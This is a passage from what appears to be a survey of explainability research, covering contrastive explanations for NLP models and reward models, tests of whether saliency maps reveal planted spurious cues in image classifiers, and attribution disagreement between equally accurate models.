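Medical vocabulary does not help distinguish a dentist from a surgeon, so its score for that question is zero. The projection does not affect these scores, because each fraction in the formula depends only on $u \cdot h$, which the projection preserves. The same scores follow from the two labels' ordinary probabilities, so the explanation is contrastive because of the choice of Q.

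To check the method, Jacovi and colleagues planted a cue in MNLI, a dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs. In one version, every hypothesis labelled "entailment" began with "Indeed," and all the others began with "Though,". The opening word distinguished entailment from the other two labels, but not those two from each other. In 96 to 98 per cent of cases, the method ranked the opening word first when that word distinguished the labels being compared, and ranked another word first when it did not.

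They then examined an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. When they removed information about word overlap from $h$, the score for "entailment" was 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil and only 0.006 with "contradiction". UNMASK also found that overlap pushes classifiers towards "entailment", and this result shows that the push comes almost entirely at the expense of "neutral". To test negation, they added it to hypotheses by hand without changing the meaning, for instance by rewriting "The street is crowded" as "The street is not empty". The added negation favoured "contradiction" mainly over "entailment".

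On real biographies, gender had the largest effect on the choice between "paralegal" and "attorney". In this dataset, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys are men. Removing all linear information about gender from $h$ gave a score of 0.80, whereas masking names and pronouns in the text gave about 0.11. Other words may still convey gender after masking. But because gender and occupation are so closely correlated here, removing gender information from $h$ may also have removed information about occupation, so the score of 0.80 probably overstates the model's reliance on gender.

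### Why a language model chose one word over another

A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, so a complete explanation of one choice would have to cover grammar, meaning and style. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution mostly highlights "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". A contrastive attribution highlights "dog" when it explains why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

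Their erasure method deletes one input word at a time and compares the effects on two candidate next words. If $q(t \mid x)$ is the model's output for the chosen word $t$, $f$ is the foil and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without word $i$, the attribution to word $i$ is

$$S_i = \big(q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

If deleting "from" lowers the outputs for "barking" and "crying" by 4 each, "from" gets a score of 0. If deleting "dog" lowers the output for "barking" by 3 and the output for "crying" by 1, "dog" gets a score of 2. Yin and Neubig also give gradient versions, which approximate this with less computation by taking the gradient of the difference between the two outputs.

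They tested the attributions on sentence pairs in which grammar determines which earlier word is relevant to the prediction, as when "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". In GPT-2 and a similar model, the contrastive attributions generally ranked the relevant word higher than the ordinary ones did, especially when that word was far from the predicted word. When it came immediately before the predicted word, the ordinary version of one gradient method did much better for GPT-2, perhaps because that version tends to highlight the preceding word regardless of its relevance. The test also assumes that the model uses the grammatically relevant word. If the model used something else, a faithful attribution would get a low score.

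Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely, with different explanations or none. The students made 4,000 guesses, and GPT-2 was right in half of the examples.

| | None | Gradient | Contrastive gradient | Erasure | Contrastive erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 61.4% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| Correct guesses where GPT-2 was wrong | 48.3% | 49.8% | 52.3% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
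| Explanations that students called useful | | 62.1% | 63.9% | 46.5% | 64.9% |

Making the explanations contrastive improved the students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, a gain that was barely statistically significant. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did little better than chance with any of the explanations. They called the contrastive erasure explanations useful far more often than the ordinary ones, but their guesses improved only slightly, so ratings of usefulness are a poor substitute for measuring what people can predict.

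### Fifteen ways to change a reward model's preference

Developers use reward models to train language models to give answers that people prefer. A reward model gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. The score means little except in comparison with others, so it is natural to ask why one response scored higher than another. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) answer this in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* by editing the responses along 15 named attributes, including harmlessness, correctness, clarity and verbosity.

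For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in a response and then uses them to rewrite it, making the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring one better. Jiang and colleagues compare each rewritten response with the other original, which gives 30 new comparisons. An edit that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. For example, if a response still scores higher than the other after being made ruder, its politeness was not decisive.

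The study covered three small open models, two with 0.4 billion parameters (v1 and v2) and one with 1.4 billion. At least one edit to each response reversed the preference in 80 per cent of comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness and 69 per cent from one about harmlessness. On a third dataset, with much longer responses, the figure was 33 per cent. Two other ways of generating edits reached at most 26 per cent, mainly because their edits weren't aimed at reversing the original preference.

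Jiang and colleagues then counted how often editing each attribute reversed a model's preference, using the same edited responses for all three models. When they edited the higher-scoring responses in the harmlessness data, the attributes ranked very differently for v2 than for the other two models. The v2 model was most sensitive to harmlessness, private information, neutrality and whether the response avoided answering. Only v2 had been trained on this dataset, so the result is some evidence that the method detects real differences between models.

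GPT-4o's edits were meant to make the better response worse than the other one. Where they succeeded, a good reward model should change its preference, so a high reversal rate is not in itself a fault. The rate also depends on how far apart the original scores were and how heavily the text was rewritten. On the two datasets with short responses, the average word-level edit distance was above 0.6, so these edits changed far more of the text than MiCE's edits to film reviews did.

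The clearest fault emerged from one example about betting on dog fights. The higher-scoring response avoided the question by asking what the user meant, and when GPT-4o added the words "the hell", v2 gave it a higher score. So did one of two larger reward models, each with eight billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues then collected 110 similar responses and tested the same insertion on all of them:

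| Reward model | Share of 110 pairs in which the rude version scored higher |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 75% |
| v1, 0.4 billion | 51% |
| v2, 0.4 billion | 56% |
| Llama OffsetBias, 8 billion | 30% |
| Llama Skywork, 8 billion | 15% |

The forward test measured the fault that the search had suggested. The two larger models still preferred the rude version in some cases, though they ranked 22nd and 7th on a leading benchmark for reward models at the time.

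### Whether a contrast helps people decide

All these methods need a foil. MiCE uses the model's second choice, but a person may be wondering about a different option. Buçinca and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict what an average person would choose, and used that prediction as the foil. In their study, the AI recommended a physical exercise to suit someone's goals, fitness and equipment. If it recommended exercise A and the predicted human choice was B, the explanation covered only the differences between A and B.

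They assigned 628 people to five conditions. One group had no AI support, and another received conventional explanations that listed all the reasons for A. The other three received contrastive explanations whose foil was the predicted human choice, a random exercise, or the participant's own initial choice. Explanations with the predicted foil improved people's independent decision-making skill significantly more than conventional explanations did, and decisions made with AI support were no less accurate.

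The predicted foil and the participant's own choice led to similar learning and accuracy, but people felt more competent and autonomous with the predicted foil, which didn't require them to commit to an answer first. The advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant, so some of the benefit may come from comparing any two options, whether or not the comparison addresses a likely mistake.

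The experiment measured how well people learned about exercise, not how well they understood the AI. A language model wrote the explanations and added common-sense knowledge, so an explanation could help people learn about exercise without being faithful to the AI's reasoning. The experiment also measured only short-term learning.

### One edit, one input, one model

Often, several small edits would each change the same decision. For a car in a city, changing either the object or the background changes the output of max(*a*,*b*), so a user who sees only the object edit would not learn that the background matters. The same problem occurs with MiCE on real text. Its edits to the 76 film reviews affected only about 30 per cent of the original words that the human editors had changed, although both sets of edits reversed the label. The researcher's measure of distance and the order of the search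 determine which edit the user sees. Showing several different edits, as Jiang and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

An edit also explains the decision on only one input. In the dog-fight example, "the hell" raised the scores from both v2 and Llama OffsetBias. Over the 110 pairs, however, v2 favoured the rude version 56 per cent of the time, which is not clearly different from chance, and Llama OffsetBias usually favoured the polite one. A user who generalised from the first example would wrongly conclude that both models tend to favour rudeness.

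An edit that changes one model's output also may not change another's. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, v1 and v2 both gave a higher score to a response that withheld private information about a phone number. Five of the edits to that response reversed v1's preference, but only two of those five reversed v2's. This is not direct evidence of underspecification, because the two models have the same architecture but different training data and were not matched for accuracy. The predictors *a* and *b* are a clearer example of underspecification, since they are equally accurate but only *b* responds to the background.

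How much it matters that explanations differ between models depends on what the user wants from them. If two models rely on different features, faithful explanations of their decisions should differ. But a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what to change before applying again. If the bank has since retrained its model, the change that would have reversed the first decision may not get the next application approved, even if the new model is just as accurate. The bank could test possible changes on several retrained models and recommend only the changes that work on most of them.

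## Testing attribution methods on models with a known spurious cue

A contrastive test can only check a feature that someone has thought to change. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical cancer detector that learns from the X-rays of a general hospital and a cancer centre. If the cancer centre stamps the time on its images, the detector may treat the timestamp as a sign of cancer. A tester who suspects this can run a contrastive test on the timestamp. Developers who don't yet suspect a particular feature often look for a hint in a saliency map, a feature attribution drawn as an image in which the most important pixels are brightest.

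To test whether saliency maps give reliable hints, researchers need models whose spurious cues they already know. Natural datasets are unsuitable because nobody has a complete list of the cues in them. Researchers therefore plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the saliency maps reveal it.

### X-rays with a planted hospital tag

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

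A model may ignore a planted cue if the rest of the image is informative enough, so the team used a contrastive test to confirm reliance. For a cue $c$ planted in class $j$, the spurious score is

$$P\big(f(x^{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $x^{+c}$ is the same image with the cue added. If a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.90. The team called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

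They then compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Map | Compared with | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection (K-SSD) | Spurious model, image with the cue | A map of the cue alone | The method finds a cue that the model uses |
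| Cause for concern (CCM) | Spurious model, image without the cue | Normal model, same image | The map would not alert a user |
| False alarm (FAM) | Normal model, image with the cue | Spurious model, same image | The map looks the same whether or not the model uses the cue |
| False alarm against ground truth (FAM-GT) | Normal model, image with the cue | A map of the cue alone | The method blames a cue that the model ignores |

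The team tested four attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the image, and Guided Backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals. With the tag, the scores were as follows:

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hand X-rays: model uses tag, ignores tag | Knee X-rays: uses, ignores | Dogs: uses, ignores |
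|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

*In each pair, the first number is K-SSD and the second is FAM-GT.*

The methods highlight the tag almost as much when the model ignores it as when the model uses it. Averaged over the table, the similarity is 0.68 for models that use the tag and 0.60 for models that don't. For dogs, the gradient maps of the normal models resembled the tag slightly more than those of the spurious models. These scores measure how similar images look, not how often a method would mislead a user. Still, they show that a bright tag on a saliency map is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag.

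On images without the tag, the similarity between the maps of spurious and normal models was 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a user who didn't know about the tag. However, by their own rule of thumb, the lower scores mean the maps differed considerably. We can't tell whether the tag caused the difference, since two normal models with different seeds may also produce different maps. A comparison between normal models would have provided a baseline.

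### The blurred background

With the blur, K-SSD fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks. The team didn't test why, but a likely reason is that a tag adds sharp edges in a small area, whereas a blur removes detail from a large area and leaves little for a map to highlight.

The size of the drop is uncertain. An appendix table lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the hand X-ray blur models on a measure the paper doesn't define. For the tag models, the values of this measure are fairly close to K-SSD, so it may be the same quantity. If it is, the blur was not clearly harder for saliency maps. Concept activation, which doesn't use SSIM, also performed poorly on the blur, which gives the team's conclusion some independent support.

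### Concepts, training images and 200 users

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how strongly a model's score for a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. The user collects images that contain the concept, and a simple classifier finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images. TCAV then tests whether moving the activations in this direction raises the class score.

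TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. But when the team tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the spurious and normal models gave similar results, so a user has to suspect the tag already to find it with TCAV. The team also tried ACE, which proposes concepts by dividing images into segments. ACE isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

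The third type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When a spurious model was given a test image with the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had the cue. Here too, the user has to choose a test image with the cue and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

To see how people would use these explanations, the team asked 200 participants to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The team warned some participants but not others about possible spurious cues.

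| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, the explanations still had some effect. SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the spurious model 3, one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical user became less confident without rejecting the model. No participant could add a tag to an image and watch the prediction change, which is how the researchers had identified the spurious models.

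### Data that force a model to use a cue

Adebayo and colleagues checked after training whether a model relied on the planted cue, whereas Zhou and colleagues modified the data so that any accurate model had to use it. Zhou and colleagues criticised earlier benchmarks for assuming that a model uses a feature just because the feature predicts the label. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced one of these benchmarks, which added foreground objects to background scenes. When the object and the scene both predict the label, a model can reach high accuracy from the scene alone, and an explanation that ignores the object is correct for such a model.

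To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues first weaken the original features. In a task with two species of bird, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and otherwise switch it. At $r = 0.5$, the bird's appearance carries no information about the label. They then alter every image that has a particular new label, for instance by adding a watermark. A model that scores well above 50 per cent on enough test images must be using the watermark.

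The measure of success is the share of the total attribution that falls in the altered region $R$, where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ out of $D$ pixels:

$$\text{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

For an almost perfect model, this should be close to 100 per cent. The same is true for images without the watermark, because the empty region leads the model to choose the other label.

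The team trained 100 image classifiers with five types of alteration: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Seventy of the classifiers scored above 95 per cent. None of the five attribution methods consistently gave the altered region nearly all the attribution. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. When the altered region covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP gave it 69 per cent of the attribution on average, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

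Above $r = 0.5$, the bird's appearance becomes useful again, and Shapley values set a limit on how much credit it can take. Suppose the model is perfect. Its accuracy is 1 with the watermark region alone or with the whole image, 0.5 with neither, and at most $r$ with the bird alone. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can arrive gives the watermark region at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - r)$$

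The total to share is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the region's share is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70 per cent at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's attributions declined as expected for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions because the weights determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The model was over 97 per cent accurate, so it had to be using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words but received only 8.6 per cent of the attention.

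### Words that cannot affect the prediction

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) use a two-part model trained on real beer reviews, with no planted cues. One part selects a few words from each review, and the other predicts the rating from those words alone.

This design doesn't guarantee that the unselected words are irrelevant. The model might select only "very" from the phrase "very good" and use it as a code for the whole phrase, so "good" would affect the rating without being selected. To exclude such cases, the team runs the model again on the selected words alone. If it selects all of them again, deleting the rest of the review has not changed the rating. The team also requires at least one selected word whose removal changes the rating by 0.1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation then makes a clear error if it ranks an unselected word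 above this selected word.

They tested SHAP, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered versions of the input, and L2X, which trains another network to pick out the important words. The most serious error is to rank an unselected word first:

| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| SHAP | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| L2X | 6.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% |

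*Share of reviews in which the method ranked an unselected word first, for models that predict three aspects of the rating.*

The methods ranked at least one unselected word above a clearly relevant one in 9 to 32 per cent of reviews. These are true error rates, which SSIM can't provide, but they cover only the 12 to 23 per cent of reviews that met both conditions. Whether some of these rankings are errors depends on how one defines importance. In "The movie was good, it was actually nice", a model might use only "nice" but would use "good" if "nice" were missing. LIME and SHAP then give "good" some credit, just as Baseline Shapley credits both features of max(*a*,*b*). Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the test for methods like L2X, which are meant to identify the words the model uses in the given sentence.

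### Information that a classifier can detect

SSIM might miss evidence of a spurious cue in a saliency map. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, first show that SSIM is hard to interpret. In a simulation, replacing ideal maps with pure noise lowered K-SSD only from 1.000 to 0.965, even though the noise maps were useless.

They propose training a classifier to take the place of the user. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned to distinguish the explanations of 70 spurious models from those of 70 normal ones, and the team then tested it on the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50 per cent is chance. The results for Integrated Gradients were:

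| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other class without cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other class without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

*dSprites and 3dshapes are the two sets of images. "Other class without cue" means images that lack the cue and belong to a class in which the team did not plant it.*

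On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always recognise a spurious model from its saliency map of an image unrelated to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these maps that a person could use, although they didn't test this with users. Rankings of training images and extracted concepts also contained some information about whether a model was spurious, with overall scores of 57 to 89 per cent.

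This is good evidence against the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown cue. The result doesn't yet help a tester find such a cue, because the team trained the classifier on 140 models they had already sorted by their use of the cue. The classifier may also have detected other effects of training on altered images rather than reliance on the cue. A stronger test would train the classifier on models with some cues and apply it to models with a different one.

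### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The false alarms have held up in newer work. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In one, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in the last, none did. The table gives the models' AUC, multiplied by 100:

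| Trained with | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark on half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The models in the top row do much worse when the watermark stops predicting the label, which shows that they rely on it. The models in the middle row perform about equally well on all three tests.

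Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every test image with and without the watermark. They measured the importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variance in this measure, while whether it had predicted the label in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model. This also fits the suggestion that a blur is hard to detect because it removes edges.

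Highlighting the watermark is sometimes correct. The models trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked images, so the watermark did affect their output. A model that has learned to disregard the watermark may still have to process it to subtract it from the image of the animal underneath. Reliance in the top row was also only partial, so even a perfect method might not have shown a very large difference. Still, a method that detects reliance should separate the top two rows much better than these did.

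Newer evidence is mixed on whether attribution maps can reveal a cue that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training images and applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions whose internal features most support a class, to a misclassified image without the patch. The map could not reveal the patch, so the study turned to methods that search the training data. A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) found the opposite. Its model had learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". On images without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a gradient map. An empty corner has no edges to attract attribution, so a bright spot there is a better hint that the model relies on a spurious cue than a bright spot on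 a visible watermark. But the demonstration used only one small model and a cue in a fixed position.

Together, the newer results support Adebayo and colleagues' warning about false alarms more firmly than their conclusion that maps give no sign of an unknown cue. These results come from image models, and Clark and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Changing the type of explanation may not solve the problem, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that newer methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

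### Attribution as a source of hypotheses

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that imperfect explanations can still generate useful hypotheses if researchers validate them. A false alarm then leads to only one unnecessary contrastive test. The usual example of success is a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues of a classifier that used a photographer's watermark to recognise horses. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), researchers found this cue by grouping similar saliency maps and looking for unusual groups.

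Clark and colleagues question this example because the method used in 2019 also highlights watermarks that don't predict the label. The watermark in the horse data did predict the label, so the discovery stands, but their result raises doubts about how much the attribution contributed to it. If an edge filter would have drawn attention to the same watermark, a careful look at the images might have been enough to find it.

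Defenders can also object that planted cues are unlike natural ones, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to make the planted features more realistic. Attribution could do better or worse on natural cues. Camburu and colleagues point out that models trained on synthetic tasks may learn simpler functions, which makes them easier to explain. Many natural cues, such as lighting or the type of scanner, are also more diffuse than a tag, so attribution may do worse on them. However, natural cues are often common, and a user who browses maps of ordinary training images will probably come across a cue that appears throughout one class, whereas the CCM test uses only images without the cue.

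To find rarer cues, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into segments, records the average saliency of each, and combines the results across a dataset. It reports that this detects shortcuts found in only a small fraction of images. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a vision transformer for features that strongly affect the prediction of a class but rarely occur with it in unbiased data. It proposes spurious cues for classes such as "hummingbird" without human annotation. Both methods could give a tester a short list of edits to try.

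Attribution is more useful when people can act on it. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) gave eight users attributions for a model's internal components, then let them strengthen or weaken those components. With attributions alone, all eight looked for associations between components and predictions. Once they could intervene, all eight completed at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis before testing it. Two found a correct fix by trying changes without a hypothesis, so attributions can also help testers decide where to start experimenting.

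## Models with equal accuracy and different explanations

Developers usually compute feature attributions for one trained model. If they retrain it with another random seed, they may get an equally accurate model whose attributions rank different features highest. This disagreement could be a convenient sign of underspecification, because developers can measure it without designing a stress test. It also leaves them unsure which explanation to give a user.

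### Measuring underspecification with attributions

Hinns, Fan and colleagues tried this on models of COVID-19 transmission in *An Initial Study of Machine Learning Underspecification using Feature Attribution Explainable AI* (2021). Each of their 3,937 records describes one UK region on one day between March 2020 and early 2021. The features include the number of infections and how long each control measure, such as closing schools or pubs, had been in force. The models predict whether the reproduction number is at least 1, which means that each infected person infects at least one other on average.

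The team drew random samples of 11 sizes, from 100 to 3,500 records, and trained 100 random forests on each. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. They used SHAP to estimate each forest's Shapley values, added these up over the dataset, and ranked the features by the totals. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If two forests rank three features identically except for swapping the last two, $\tau$ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The agreement among $K$ forests is the average over all pairs:

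$$T = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \tau_{ij}$$

Agreement and accuracy both rose with sample size. Both also rose on four other datasets before levelling off. Hinns and colleagues conclude that more data usually helps address underspecification.

Hinns (2022), in *Quantifying Underspecification in Machine Learning with Explainable AI*, later refined the measure. The original formula adds signed values over the dataset, so a feature that raises the prediction on some days and lowers it on others can end up with a total near zero. The new version compares the forests' attributions for one test record at a time and then averages the results. Hinns also tried other measures of similarity. He reran the COVID-19 study on records from before November 2020, because a new variant and then vaccines changed the spread of the disease after that. The table gives the correlation of each measure with ordinary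 measures of performance as the training sample grew:

| Measure of agreement | COVID-19, with accuracy | COVID-19, with variance of predictions | House prices, with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | −0.94 | −0.97 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | −0.94 | −0.97 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.71 | −0.72 | +0.86 |

On the house-price dataset, agreement by Kendall's measure fell as the models improved, when it should have risen. That dataset has 79 features, and across five datasets the measure did worse on those with more features. This is probably because it counts every pair of features equally, including many whose attributions are close to zero and whose order is random.

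The other two measures follow accuracy and the variance of predictions so closely that it is unclear what they add. Only the amount of training data changed in these experiments, and most things about a model become more stable with more data. A stronger test would hold accuracy and sample size fixed and check whether pipelines with lower agreement also vary more under stress.

High agreement is also weak evidence that a pipeline is well specified. Suppose we train random forests on the bird and car pictures, in which the object always matches the background. About half the trees in each forest would use the object and half the background, so every forest would behave much like (*a*+*b*)/2. Their attributions would be nearly identical, and their agreement under the cosine measure would be almost perfect. Yet a predictor that used only the object and one that used only the background would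 still fit the data equally well, even if we added more pictures of the same kind.

### Disagreement that predictions do not reveal

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) studied explanations of individual decisions in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) report in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* that this study showed underspecification can produce large disagreement between explanations. Brunet and colleagues also found that neither disagreement between predictions nor a model's uncertainty reliably indicates where explanations disagree.

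This is compatible with the correlations that Hinns found, because those describe whole datasets as they grow. With the data fixed, two models can disagree in their attributions but not their predictions, or the reverse. The predictors *a* and *b* give the same output for every picture in the data, but their attributions at (1,1) are (1,0) and (0,1). Conversely, two models whose outputs differ by a constant may label borderline inputs differently, but their attributions are identical because an attribution depends only on changes in the output.

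In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail divided the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways and, for each division, trained a model at each of 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points on average, and their predictions agreed 98.97 per cent of the time. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and in weakly regularised models in none. Bensmail also grouped the models by their predicted probabilities and by their attributions, and the two groupings were almost unrelated.

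However, the strongly regularised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions. The difference is small but consistent, so the models are equally accurate only within a tolerance, which Bensmail sets at one percentage point. A researcher with a much stricter tolerance could use accuracy to choose between them.

### Different features or a noisy explainer

When two equally accurate models have different attributions, the models may use different features. The difference may also come from the explanation method, even if the models use much the same features. LIME, for example, alters the input at random, so it can give different explanations for the same model each time it is run.

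How much two models' explanations disagree depends on the explanation method as well as the models. Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 neural networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed that sets the initial weights. They estimated how often the explanations of two networks' predictions for the same person would have the same five most important features, with the same signs. For a dataset of credit-card defaults, the estimate was 0 per cent with SmoothGrad, a gradient method, and 29 per cent with DeepSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values. For another credit dataset, SmoothGrad gave more agreement than DeepSHAP. These differences need not be noise, since a gradient measures the response to a tiny change and a Shapley value measures the effect of replacing a feature.

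To separate the sources of disagreement, we can vary one at a time. Bensmail did this with a reconstruction of a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation. The study fitted the model 20 times on different samples from the same 915 tumour records and listed the 50 most important of 22,835 genes for each fit. Two lists typically had only about nine genes in common. Because each fit had its own test patients, the lists might have differed simply because they explained different people. Bensmail therefore compared their overlap, the number of shared genes divided by the number on either list, under three conditions:

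| Comparison, with 40 patients per list | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same model, different patients | 0.887 |
| Different models, same patients | 0.108 |
| Different models, different patients | 0.099 |

The lists changed almost completely when the model changed but hardly at all when the patients changed, so they were not just sampling noise. However, these models are weaker evidence about underspecification because they had different training data and were not matched for accuracy. Their AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.883, though some of that range probably reflects the small test sets.

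A stable attribution could still be wrong about what the model uses. The contrastive test checks this by editing the disputed feature and comparing the models' outputs. The attributions of *a* and *b* disagree about the background. If we replace the nature background behind a bird with a city, the output of *a* stays at 1 and that of *b* falls to 0, so the attributions differ because the models respond differently to the background. If both outputs had changed by the same amount, at least one of the attributions would be wrong.

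This test is harder to run on genes. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so changing one while keeping the rest fixed may produce data that matches no real tissue. Bensmail suspects that these correlations cause the disagreement, since models can get similar information from different genes. When the study combined the 1,000 genes into uncorrelated components, the explanations no longer fell into different groups. But this step also discarded much of the data, so the result does not prove that correlation was the cause. Editing a group of correlated genes together could avoid some unrealistic inputs, but it would show only whether a model relies on the group, not which gene it uses.

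### Averaging explanations over an ensemble

If retrained models use different features, averaging their explanations can misrepresent each model. The attributions of *a* and *b* average to (0.5,0.5), which would lead users to believe wrongly that the background matters to *a* and the object matters to *b*.

The average of the attributions for models *a* and *b* correctly describes a third model, (*a*+*b*)/2. Gradients and Shapley values are linear in the model, so averaging the attributions of several models gives the attribution of the model that averages their outputs. The averaged explanation is therefore faithful if the developer uses the averaged model, or ensemble, to make the decisions.

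Ley and colleagues propose doing this. They compared ordinary ensembles with two ways of getting more variety out of a few trained networks. One adds small random changes to a network's weights and averages the resulting copies. The other trains a curve between two networks along which accuracy stays nearly constant, then averages networks sampled from the curve. The table gives the chance that two single networks, or two ensembles built from four networks each, agree on a person's five most important features and their signs:

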